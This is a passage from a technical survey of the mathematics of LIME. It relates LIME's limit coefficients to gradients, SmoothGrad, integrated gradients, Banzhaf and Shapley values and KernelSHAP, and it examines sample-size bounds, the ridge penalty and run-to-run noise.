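The main result of Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper, Theorem 3.1, relates LIME to the gradient of a linear model. In their simplified variant, weighting turns each Gaussian column, with standard deviation $\sigma$, into another Gaussian. Its mean is the weighted mean $\tilde\mu_j$ from the critical-bandwidth calculation, and its variance is $\tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}$. Let the bin of $\xi_j$ run from $l_j$ to $r_j$, and let $q_j$ be the probability that a weighted value falls in it. If the model has slope $a_j$ in column $j$, the limit coefficient is

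$$\beta_j=\kappa_j\,a_j,\qquad \kappa_j=\frac{\tilde\sigma}{q_j(1-q_j)}\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\sigma}\right)-\varphi\!\left(\frac{r_j-\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The factor $\kappa_j$ is the weighted average of the column inside the bin minus the weighted average outside.

Since $a_j$ is the partial derivative of $f$, the paper describes the coefficients as proportional to the gradient. This holds only within each column, because each column has its own factor $\kappa_j$. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a bandwidth of 1, $\kappa_j$ is 1.14 at $\xi_j=1$ and 0.13 at $\xi_j=0.5$. A column with slope 5 at $\xi_j=0.5$ therefore gets a smaller coefficient (0.64) than one with slope 1 at $\xi_j=1$ (1.14).

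The coefficient can also have the opposite sign from the slope. By symmetry, the factor $\kappa_j$ is −1.14 at $\xi_j=-1$, so a column that raises the output gets a negative coefficient there. The factor is negative whenever the bin's midpoint lies below the weighted mean, and it is zero at the critical bandwidth. By the theorem, a column with zero slope always gets a coefficient of zero.

A gradient and a binned coefficient also have different units. Measuring age in months instead of years divides the gradient by 12 but leaves the default LIME coefficient unchanged, because the bins scale with the data.

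To test the result on a nonlinear model, Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel ridge regressor on the 13-column Boston housing data. They estimated the regressor's partial derivatives at $\xi$ and multiplied each by $\kappa_j$. At a bandwidth of 1, the products roughly matched LIME's coefficients. This test was fairly easy because the regressor used a Gaussian kernel of width 5, so its slopes would have changed little where LIME's weights are large. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that a bound on the model's curvature near $\xi$ could replace the assumption of linearity if the bandwidth is not too large.

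For a model with more curvature, it helps to write the default coefficient as a weighted sum of slopes. Consider a smooth model of one column, and let $P_{\text{in}}(t)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(t)$ be the probabilities that a value drawn inside or outside the bin of $\xi$ exceeds $t$. Writing each output as the model's value at the left end of the range plus the integral of its slope gives

$$\beta_j=\int f'(t)\,\big[P_{\text{in}}(t)-P_{\text{out}}(t)\big]\,dt .$$

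With more columns, the same formula holds for the model's output averaged over the other columns. The bracket is positive when $t$ is below the bin, because every value inside the bin then exceeds $t$, and negative when $t$ is above it. LIME therefore gives positive weight to slopes below the bin and negative weight to slopes above it.

For the column that is uniform on $[-10,10]$, suppose $\xi_j$ is between 0 and 5 and the model has a slope of 1 everywhere. The slopes below the bin that contains the input contribute 3.33 to the coefficient, those inside it contribute 0.83 and those above it contribute −0.83. The total is the multiplier of 3.33 found earlier, and only a quarter of it comes from the input's own bin. If the model is instead flat up to 5 and then rises with a slope of 1, the coefficient is −0.83, although the gradient at $\xi$ is zero.

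A gradient also defines a tangent line, which matches the model exactly at $\xi$. LIME's surrogate generally does not match the model there, even when the model is linear. For a linear model, the formula for the surrogate's prediction at $\xi$ in Corollary 3.1 of the 2020 paper simplifies to the model's output at a different point, whose coordinates are the weighted averages inside the bins that contain $\xi$. For $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ at $\xi=(1,\,0.5)$, with the same kind of columns and a bandwidth of 1, those averages are 1.18 and 0.33, so the surrogate predicts 8.5, while the model returns 5. Over 100 repetitions of a similar experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the errors concentrated around the nonzero value predicted by the theory, so more samples would not remove them.

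### LIME without bins

The link to gradients is much closer when LIME fits its surrogate to the raw values. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares such a variant, C-LIME (for "continuous"), with SmoothGrad. C-LIME draws samples from a Gaussian centred on $\xi$, weights them equally and fits an ordinary linear regression with no penalty. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over Gaussian samples around the input because the gradient at a single point can be erratic.

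They proved that the two methods have the same expected explanation. If the Gaussian has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the limit coefficient of C-LIME is

$$\beta_j=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x_j,f(x))}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\right].$$

The first equality is the usual formula for a regression slope when the features are independent. The second is Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts. In one dimension, the Gaussian density $g$ satisfies $g'(x)=-\frac{x-\xi}{\sigma^2}g(x)$, so

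$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\int (x-\xi)f(x)g(x)\,dx=-\int f(x)g'(x)\,dx=\int f'(x)g(x)\,dx .$$

For $f(x)=x^2$, C-LIME returns a slope of 14 at $\xi=7$ and −14 at $\xi=-7$, whereas binned LIME gives both inputs the same coefficient.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires a model without jumps. Suppose the model returns 1 above $\xi$ and 0 below. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME returns $0.4/\sigma$, because the regression fits a slope to the difference between the two sides. The same happens with decision trees.

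Their experiments with neural networks support the theorem. They trained small networks on simulated data, bankruptcy records and online shopping sessions, and computed both explanations for every test input. The two explanations converged as the number of samples grew and were close with about 100 samples.

They also proved that both explanations change gradually as $\xi$ moves, whereas binned LIME's explanation can jump when $\xi$ crosses a bin edge. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, their bound on the rate of change is $G/(2\sigma)$. That constant is slightly too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, where $G=1$, the average slope changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero. The proof drops a factor of 2 in measuring the difference between two Gaussians. The conclusion holds if the bound is changed to $0.8\,G/\sigma$.

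C-LIME has no distance weights, and adding LIME's Gaussian weight would only narrow the neighbourhood over which it averages the gradient. A Gaussian density around $\xi$ multiplied by this weight is another Gaussian around $\xi$, with the smaller variance $\tilde\sigma^2$.

The centre of the samples matters much more. If LIME draws them around the mean of the training data, the weighted Gaussian is centred on $\tilde\mu$ instead of $\xi$. With ten standardised columns and the default bandwidth of 2.37, an input at $\xi_j=2$ has $\tilde\mu_j=0.30$. For a model that adds the squares of the columns, the coefficient is 0.6, although the slope at the input is 4. Switching off the bins is therefore not enough for LIME to estimate the gradient at $\xi$.

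For a linear model, the centre makes no difference because the slope is the same everywhere. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, proved a version of this for LIME with Gaussian samples, distance weights and the ridge penalty. If $y=Xa$, where $X$ holds the raw samples and $a$ the model's slopes, the fitted coefficients are

$$(X^\top WX+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top WX\,a .$$

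As in the default version, the penalty becomes negligible as $n$ grows, which leaves $a$.

Wang and colleagues used the theorem to motivate a test on simulated data with known relationships, many of them nonlinear. When they raised both the number of samples and the bandwidth to 10,000, LIME ranked the features more accurately but got the direction of their effects right less often. They compared LIME's output with the process that generated the data, so errors in the trained models also affected the results. Even so, the test shows that a guarantee for linear models is a weak basis for choosing settings for other models.

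### Slope or contribution?

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put LIME and seven other methods into one framework, in which each fits a linear model to $f$ but they differ in where they sample and how they measure error. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the gradients of $f$. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, multiply each feature by a random 0 or 1 and match the outputs of $f$. This version of LIME therefore has no bins, and switching a feature off sets it to zero.

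For a linear model with slopes $a_j$, the methods that add noise return $a_j$, while those that multiply by zeros and ones return $a_j\xi_j$. The first number is a slope and the second a contribution, the amount the output would lose if the feature became zero. The default versions of LIME also return a slope times a distance from some alternative:

| Method | Result for a linear model |
|---|---|
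| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | $a_j$ |
| LIME that replaces features with zero | $a_j\xi_j$ |
| LIME, table | $a_j$ × (average in the bin of $\xi$ − average in the other bins) |
| LIME, image | sum over the superpixel's pixels of slope × (pixel − replacement) |
| LIME, text | roughly $a_j$ × the word's TF-IDF value × a constant |

Slopes and contributions are both valid results. Someone deciding which value to change needs slopes, while someone asking what produced a prediction may prefer contributions. Han and colleagues recommend slopes for continuous data because they require a linear explanation of a linear model to recover the model itself, which even correctly computed contributions don't do.

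Experiments by Han and colleagues show the same division. They explained a neural network with three hidden layers that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. LIME's explanations resembled those of KernelSHAP and other contribution methods, while SmoothGrad's resembled plain gradients. When they tested which method best identified unimportant features, the contribution methods did better if they set features to zero, and the gradient methods did better if they added noise. Such a benchmark therefore partly favors methods whose perturbations resemble its own.

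They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem that an explanation accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because if no linear formula fits the model everywhere, any given formula fails somewhere, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that place.

### Integrated gradients on images

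For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and *integrated gradients*, a method that averages a model's gradient along the straight line from a reference image to the input. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's two values. They take LIME's replacement image $\bar\xi$ as the reference, so the average gradient at pixel $u$ is

$$g_u=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big((1-t)\,\xi+t\,\bar\xi\big)\,dt .$$

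Using these averages as slopes gives the linear approximation $f(x)\approx f(\bar\xi)+\sum_u g_u(x_u-\bar\xi_u)$. It is exact at both $\bar\xi$ and $\xi$, because integrating the gradient along the line recovers the whole change in output. Applying LIME's formula for linear models to it gives

$$\beta_j\approx\sum_{u\in J_j}g_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

which is the sum of the integrated gradients over superpixel $j$. The gradient at $\xi$ alone would be a poor substitute, since it can be close to zero when a network is very confident.

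This derivation relies on a linear approximation, but at a large bandwidth the match is also exact for any quadratic model. Along the line, all superpixels fade in together, so $z_1z_2$ becomes $t^2$. Integrated gradients give each of the two superpixels $\int_0^1 t\,dt=\frac12$, the same as LIME. The methods first disagree on products of three variables. For $z_1z_2z_3$, integrated gradients give each superpixel $\int_0^1t^2\,dt=\frac13$, while LIME gives $\frac14$.

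Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and 1,000 from the larger ImageNet competition set. For each image, they listed the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients under each method. They computed the Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

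| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Medium convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Larger convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
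| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Two random choices of five out of 60 superpixels would have an index of about 0.05. Sharing two of the five gives an index of 0.25 and sharing three gives 0.43, so an index of 0.35 corresponds to sharing two or three. This overlap is far greater than chance, but too small to use one method in place of the other on a large network. The coefficients also differed considerably.

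The overlap falls with depth, but depth may not be the only cause, because the CIFAR-10 networks also differ in accuracy and the two collections contain very different images. Some of the disagreement on large networks may also come from LIME's sampling noise. Measuring the overlap between two LIME runs on the same image would show how much.

Where the approximation works, it takes less computation than LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 gradient evaluations per image, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries. But the approximation requires access to the model's gradient, and it fails for models whose output changes in jumps. For example, a random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are all zero, even though LIME can still give it large coefficients.

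### The attention classifier

For text, Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of their one-layer attention classifier alongside its LIME coefficients. The network turns the word at position $t$ into an embedding $e_t$, a vector that gradient methods can differentiate with respect to. As before, $r_t$ is the word's attention weight, $u_t$ its score and $f(x)$ the weighted average of the scores. With one head, the score is $u_t=w\cdot e_t$ for some vector $w$, and the match between the query and the word's key is $q\cdot k_t=c\cdot e_t$ for another vector $c$. Their Theorem 4.1 then becomes

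$$\nabla_{e_t}f=r_t\,w+\frac{r_t\,(u_t-f(x))}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\,c .$$

The first term measures how a small change to the embedding affects the output by altering the word's score. The second measures how the change affects the output by altering the attention the word receives. More attention raises the output only if the word's score is above average.

This gradient is a vector, so it has to be reduced to one number per word. Taking its length loses the sign. Multiplying it by the embedding, a method called *gradient times input*, keeps the sign and gives

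$$r_tu_t+\frac{r_t\,(u_t-f(x))}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\;q\cdot k_t .$$

Lopardo and colleagues point out that LIME and the gradient share a leading term proportional to $r_tu_t$. The gradient has this term only after it is multiplied by the embedding, because the first term of the plain gradient does not contain the word's score.

The two methods can still disagree completely. In the earlier example where every word and the placeholder have the same score $u$, all LIME coefficients are zero, but gradient times input gives each word $r_tu$, dividing the output among the positions according to their attention. They differ because LIME measures the effect of replacing a word, while gradient times input can assign part of the output to a word even when replacing it would not change the output.

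In one review from the paper, all the methods identified "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. The average and maximum attention weights instead ranked "popular" first. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the prediction.

### Banzhaf values

To compare LIME with Shapley values, treat the features as players in a game. For an image, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when LIME keeps the superpixels in the set $S$ and replaces the rest. At a very large bandwidth, a coefficient is the mean output with superpixel $j$ on minus the mean with it off. Every set of other superpixels is equally likely in both means, so the samples can be paired:

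$$\beta_j=\frac1{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the definition of the Banzhaf value, the average effect of adding player $j$ to a random set of the others.

For a table, let $v(S)$ be the average output over samples that keep the bins of exactly the columns in $S$. The other columns keep their bins independently with probability $q$, so the default coefficient is

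$$\beta_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-1-|S|}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the weighted Banzhaf value of Marichal and Mathonet at every bandwidth. With four bins, a bandwidth of about 0.67 gives $q=\frac12$, and tabular LIME then returns the ordinary Banzhaf value. At the default bandwidth, $q$ is close to $\frac14$, so smaller sets get more of the weight.

The Shapley value averages the same differences $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$, but $S$ is drawn by first choosing its size, with every size from 0 to $d-1$ equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. Large sizes therefore get as much total weight as medium ones, whereas the random sets in a Banzhaf value nearly always contain about half of the superpixels.

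A detector that needs $m$ features at once shows how much the choice matters. Adding feature $j$ changes the output only if the other $m-1$ are already present. In a random order of the features, $j$ comes last among the $m$ with probability $1/m$, which is its Shapley value. The table shows the coefficient of each needed feature. The text and image columns assume a very large bandwidth and, for text, a long document. The last column is for tabular data with ten features at the default bandwidth, with a model that returns 1 when $m$ features all fall in the same bins as those of $\xi$.

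| Features needed ($m$) | Shapley value | LIME, text | LIME, image | LIME, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.000007 |

Text LIME comes closest to Shapley values because it also draws the number of deleted words uniformly. Its regression still produces different coefficients. When a model requires three words to be present together, text LIME at the default bandwidth gives each word 0.43, while the Shapley value is 1/3. When a model requires many features together, LIME's coefficients on images and tables are too small to detect in practice, while the Shapley values still add up to 1.

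### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, obtains Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. It uses different weights. A sample that keeps $s$ of $d$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom ds\,s\,(d-s)} .$$

For $s=0$ and $s=d$, the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must be exact when all features are present and when none are.

The dog picture from earlier shows the effect. The network returns 0.9 for the full picture, 0.6 for the head alone, 0.2 for the body alone and 0.1 for neither. KernelSHAP fixes the intercept at 0.1 and requires $\beta_1+\beta_2=0.8$. The two remaining samples have equal weight, so it minimises

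$$(0.5-\beta_1)^2+(0.1-\beta_2)^2 .$$

The solution is $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.2$. LIME at its default bandwidth gives 0.7 and 0.3 from the same four outputs, because it gives the blank picture almost no weight. At a very large bandwidth, LIME also gives 0.6 and 0.2, since Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal for two players.

With more superpixels, LIME and KernelSHAP rely on very different samples. In an image with 65 superpixels, about 92% of the pictures LIME samples keep between 26 and 39 of them. Pictures in that range carry only 9% of KernelSHAP's total weight across all possible pictures, excluding the two with infinite weight. Pictures that keep a single superpixel, or all but one, carry 21%, and LIME almost never samples them.

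*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes a second difference, that KernelSHAP does not use bins. For tables, this can matter more than the difference in weights. In the example of the lender's decision tree, LIME gives the 37-year-old applicant coefficients of −0.02 for age and 0.23 for income, although being over 35 helps. If we keep LIME's bins and compute Shapley values from its four average outputs, we get −0.03 and 0.22, so the sign for age is still wrong.

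Suppose instead that a present column keeps the applicant's exact value and an absent one takes a random value from the training data. With equally full bins and the same shares above each split as before, 45% of incomes exceed 50 and 62.5% of ages exceed 35. The average outputs are then 0.419 with neither value fixed, 0.470 with only age fixed, 0.688 with only income fixed and 0.8 with both. The Shapley values are

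$$\begin{aligned}\text{age:}\quad&\tfrac12\big[(0.470-0.419)+(0.8-0.688)\big]\approx0.08,\\ \text{income:}\quad&\tfrac12\big[(0.688-0.419)+(0.8-0.470)\big]\approx0.30 .\end{aligned}$$

Age now has the right sign, because the calculation uses the applicant's actual age instead of an average over everyone between 30 and 40.

LIME's bins can also change how the columns rank for a linear model. With random replacement, a column's Shapley value is its slope times the difference between $\xi_j$ and the column's mean. For the credit score that adds one point per thousand of income and one per year of age, the Shapley values are about −7.8 for income and −5.8 for age. LIME gives −5 for income and −10.3 for age, which reverses their order by size.

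Shapley values also depend on how absent features are replaced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes drawing replacements independently of the features that are present from drawing them conditional on those features' values. The two methods generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated. If age and income rise together, conditional replacement can give credit to age in a model that uses only income. Independent replacement cannot, but like LIME it may query the model on unrealistic applicants.

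### Which axioms hold?

Game theorists justify the Shapley value by showing that only it satisfies all four of the following axioms. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations (*linearity*). Features with interchangeable effects get equal values (*symmetry*). A feature that never changes the output gets zero (*dummy*). The values add up to the prediction minus the baseline (*completeness*).

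LIME's limit coefficients always satisfy the first two, but not always the other two:

| | Table | Text | Image | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | only approximately | exact at a very large bandwidth, otherwise approximate | yes |
| Completeness | no | no | no | yes |

Symmetry applies to features that are interchangeable in the game $v$. The model $x_1+x_2$ is symmetric in its two columns, but their coefficients can differ if the columns have different bins or if $\xi$ falls in different places within them. Shapley values can differ for the same reason.

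The failures of the dummy axiom are usually small, as in the earlier examples of ignored words and superpixels.

Completeness fails by much more. For an image detector that outputs 1 when three superpixels are all present and 0 otherwise, LIME's coefficients add up to 0.75 instead of 1 at a very large bandwidth. For text at the default bandwidth, the three coefficients add up to about 1.3. Users therefore cannot read a LIME coefficient as a percentage of the prediction, the way they can with a Shapley value divided by the total.

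For additive models of images or text, such as a linear model of pixel values, LIME's coefficients add up exactly to the prediction minus a baseline. On tabular data, they add up to the average output in the cell containing $\xi$ minus the average output when every column's value falls outside its original bin. This total can differ from the prediction minus a baseline even for a linear model, because the cell's average output need not equal $f(\xi)$.

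Sarpong and Commey also list *sensitivity*, which requires a nonzero value for any feature that changes the prediction. LIME fails this when $\xi$ falls in a central bin, and Shapley values can fail it too. In a linear model with random replacement, a feature whose value equals the training mean has a Shapley value of zero, whatever its slope. This happens only exactly at the mean, whereas LIME gives zero throughout the central bin.

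## How close does an actual run come to the theoretical values?

At the default settings, a LIME coefficient usually falls within a few hundredths of its limit if the model's output lies between 0 and 1. The evidence for this comes from simulations and a simpler estimate of the noise, because the convergence theorems require impractically large samples. With a narrow bandwidth, a run can be far from the limit, and the ridge penalty can shrink the coefficients to almost zero.

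### The sample sizes in the theorems

Each theorem gives a number of samples $n$ that guarantees $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|<\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. The norm is the length of the whole vector of errors, intercept included. For a model bounded by 1, the main conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{table:}\quad n&\ge\frac{2^{15}\,d^7p^8\,e^{2/\nu^2}}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}\eta,\\ \text{text:}\quad n&\gtrsim\frac{d^9\,e^{10/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}\eta,\\ \text{image:}\quad n&\ge\frac{2^{21}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}\eta,\end{aligned}$$

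where $c$ is the average weight factor of one column and the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out a numerical constant. With an error of 0.1, a confidence of 95% and the default bandwidths, they require the following:

| | Table, 10 columns | Text, 30 words | Image, 60 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples the theorem requires | $3\times10^{20}$ | $5\times10^{85}$, times a constant | $3\times10^{49}$ |
| Samples LIME draws by default | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

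For text, the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ alone is about $3\times10^{69}$. For images, $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$ is about $2\times10^{40}$, and the rest comes from the constant, the error and the logarithm. For tables, the default bandwidth is wide and contributes little, so most of that number comes from $d^7p^8$ and the constant.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* calls its theorem "quite satisfactory to study LIME in its normal use". That description fits the theorem's formula for the limit, but not its guarantee, which is vacuous at 5,000 samples.

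### Why the bounds are so loose

The proofs bound the errors in $\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat\Gamma$ separately and add them up:

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|\le2\|\Sigma^{-1}\|\,\|\hat\Gamma-\Gamma\|+2\|\Sigma^{-1}\|^2\,\|\Gamma\|\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\| .$$

The two errors come from the same samples, however, and largely cancel. If $r_i$ is the gap between the model's output for sample $i$ and the limit surrogate's prediction, then without a penalty

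$$\hat\beta-\beta=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i\,r_i\begin{pmatrix}1\\z_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

Noise comes only from the part of the model that the surrogate cannot fit. For a model that is linear in an image's pixels, every $r_i$ is zero and the run gives the theoretical values exactly. The theorem still requires as many samples for this model as for any other with the same bound on its output.

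The bound on $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$ inflates the required $n$ even more. Garreau and Mardaoui replace every weight by the smallest possible one, which belongs to the picture with all superpixels off. At the default bandwidth that weight is 0.0003, whereas nearly all the pictures LIME samples have weights around 0.5. For 60 superpixels, their bound is $8d\,e^{1/\nu^2}\approx4\times10^9$, but a direct calculation of the norm gives about 140. Because the required $n$ grows with the fourth power of this norm, using 140 would lower it by about 30 orders of magnitude, from $3\times10^{49}$ to about $4\times10^{19}$, which is still too large to be useful.

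For text, the theory is weak in its lower bound on the denominator $c_d$. Mardaoui and Garreau get this bound by keeping only the empty document's term in a sum. At the default bandwidth the bound is $3\times10^{-16}$, while the actual value is about 0.3 for a 30-word document. They suspect $c_d$ grows with $d$ and conjecture that their bound on $\|\Sigma^{-1}\|$ is too pessimistic for long documents, partly because their runs varied only slightly more when $d$ was large.

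### A more realistic estimate of the noise

On images with many superpixels, the default weights are nearly equal, so the formula with $r_i$ gives each coefficient a standard error of about $2s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the typical size of $r_i$. For outputs between 0 and 1, $s$ is at most 0.5, so the standard error is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.03 with 1,000 samples. Similar calculations with 5,000 samples give at most about 0.016 for a ten-column table and 0.02 for a long document. These large-sample approximations are not guaranteed to hold, but they are much closer than the guarantees to what happens in practice.

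The simulations agree with the theory. Besides the tree and text experiments described earlier, *Looking Deeper* ran default LIME 100 times on linear models and on Gaussian kernels, each with 10 and with 20 columns. In all four cases, the coefficients from the runs were centred on the predicted values.

A small absolute error can still be a large relative one. For an image detector that responds only when ten particular superpixels are all on, each of the ten has a limit coefficient of 0.002, and the standard error with 1,000 samples is also 0.002. Under the sampling scheme in the analysis, about 38% of runs contain no image with all ten superpixels on, so every output and every coefficient in those runs is zero. The limit therefore describes a single run badly, although it describes the average of many runs quite well.

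Noise also grows when a few samples carry most of the weight. For a ten-column table, 5,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 2,800 equally weighted ones at $\nu=1$, but to only two or three at $\nu=0.5$. *Looking Deeper* names poor concentration at small bandwidths as its theorem's strongest limitation. It says that the required $n$ is polynomial in $d$ for $\nu<1$, which understates the problem because the factor $c^{-4d}$ grows exponentially with the number of columns at a fixed bandwidth. The theorem is pessimistic, but the difficulty is real because the number of useful samples also falls exponentially as columns are added.

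### What the ridge penalty does

The papers set $\lambda=0$ on the grounds that the penalty is small compared with a sum over thousands of samples. This reasoning assumes that the weights are not tiny.

With a single feature, we can write down the effect of the penalty exactly. Let $W_1$ be the total weight of the samples that keep the feature and $W_0$ the total weight of those that lose it. Without a penalty, the slope is the difference between the two weighted means, $\bar y_1-\bar y_0$. With one (and an unpenalised intercept, as before), it is

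$$\hat\beta_\lambda=\frac{S}{S+\lambda}\,(\bar y_1-\bar y_0),\qquad S=\frac{W_1W_0}{W_1+W_0}.$$

The number of samples affects the shrinkage only through the weights. If we multiply every weight by 0.001, the slope without a penalty stays the same, but $\lambda=1$ now shrinks the slope as much as $\lambda=1000$ did before.

This explains the earlier test in *Looking Deeper*, where only the penalty of 1,000 had a visible effect. At the test's bandwidth of 10, the weights are close to 1. About 1,250 of the 5,000 samples stay in a given bin and 3,750 leave it, so $S$ is roughly 940. A penalty of 1 should then shrink a coefficient by 0.1%, and a penalty of 1,000 should shrink it by slightly more than half.

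The test says little about narrow bandwidths, because it used a very wide one. In a table, the columns are independent after weighting, so the formula applies approximately to each column separately. For ten columns and 5,000 samples, the expected weights give:

| $\nu$ | Total weight of all samples | Share of a coefficient left at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2,590 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.97 |
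| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |

This is why coefficients vanish at small bandwidths in real runs, although their infinite-sample limits generally do not. The last two rows are optimistic, because the expected total depends on samples near $\xi$ that most runs never draw.

The penalty can shrink the coefficient heavily even when the total weight is large, because $S$ cannot exceed the smaller of $W_1$ and $W_0$. In a table with one column, 1,250 of the 5,000 samples keep the bin and have weight 1 at any bandwidth. At $\nu=0.2$, the other 3,750 have a combined weight of 0.014, so the penalty removes about 99% of the coefficient.

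At the default bandwidths, the penalty $\lambda=1$ shrinks coefficients by roughly 0.2% for tables and text and 0.8% for images, so assuming $\lambda=0$ makes little difference there. The assumption is also fairly accurate for text at $\nu=0.05$, where Mardaoui and Garreau suspected that the penalty partly caused their formula's overshoot. For a 29-word document, the penalty shrinks the differences between words' coefficients by only about 2%, so most of the overshoot must come from the large-bandwidth approximation.

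### Does the default suffer from tiny weights?

Tan and colleagues argue that it does, and that the penalty then dominates the fit. Their remedy is GLIME-Binomial, described earlier, which builds the weights into the sampling.

They weight an image with $k$ superpixels removed by $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma=0.25$, so each removed superpixel divides the weight by about nine million. According to their appendix, they explicitly set the distance to Euclidean in the experiments, citing the 2016 paper's recommendation for images. Under the cosine distance, the weights are not tiny, so the penalty does not dominate.

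Their experiments therefore apply to a much narrower neighbourhood. They explained a ResNet18 network's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels across seeds. At $\sigma=0.25$, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Giving all samples equal weight made the rankings more stable, while removing the penalty helped only a little. This suggests that the instability arises mainly because so few samples carry any weight. The penalty matters less because it doesn't change the ranking if it shrinks all coefficients by a similar factor.

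GLIME-Binomial helps considerably at moderately narrow bandwidths. With 20 superpixels, 1,000 samples and $\sigma=0.5$, the one-feature formula implies that a penalty of 1 shrinks a coefficient to about 0.002% of its unpenalized value in LIME, but only to 95% in GLIME-Binomial.

GLIME-Binomial's excellent stability scores are less convincing at $\sigma=0.25$. Tan and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.998 with 1,024 samples, but by their formula, the probability of removing a given superpixel is one in nine million. For an image with 60 superpixels, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 1,024 samples differs from the original. If the experiment followed the formula, the samples contained almost no information about which superpixels matter, so the near-identical rankings are not evidence of a good explanation.

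Their results at $\sigma=5$ are more relevant to default LIME, because GLIME-Binomial then keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.51 and weights all samples equally, almost as default LIME does under the cosine distance. With 1,024 samples the index was 0.66, meaning that two runs shared about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. The ranking can change from run to run even when individual coefficients are close to their limits, because many superpixels have similar coefficients.

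The paper also concludes from its theorems that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME, but the theorems give only upper bounds on the samples needed, and a larger upper bound does not prove slower convergence. The bound for LIME contains a factor of $2^{8d}$ in the main text and $2^{4d}$ in the appendix's proof, which the bound for GLIME-Binomial lacks. Even the GLIME-Binomial bound, which grows as $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$, comes to about $10^{34}$ samples for 20 superpixels at $\sigma=0.25$, before constants. The case for building weights into the sampling rests on the shortage of nearby samples that occurs when the bandwidth is narrow.

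### What feature selection changes

The analyses assume that LIME fits all $d$ features together. If LIME first selects $K$ features and then refits, the effect of this selection depends on whether the features are correlated across samples.

For tables, the columns are independent after weighting, so dropping some from the regression doesn't change the limit coefficients of the others. The same holds for images at a very large bandwidth. In text, words tend to remain together in the perturbed samples, so the coefficient of a word in the regression includes part of the effect of the words LIME drops. Suppose a model returns the share of a document's 30 distinct words that remain. With all 30 in the regression, each gets a coefficient of 0.033. With only ten, each gets about 0.08 at the default bandwidth, roughly 2.4 times as much. This happens even though the model is additive, and more samples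 would not correct it.

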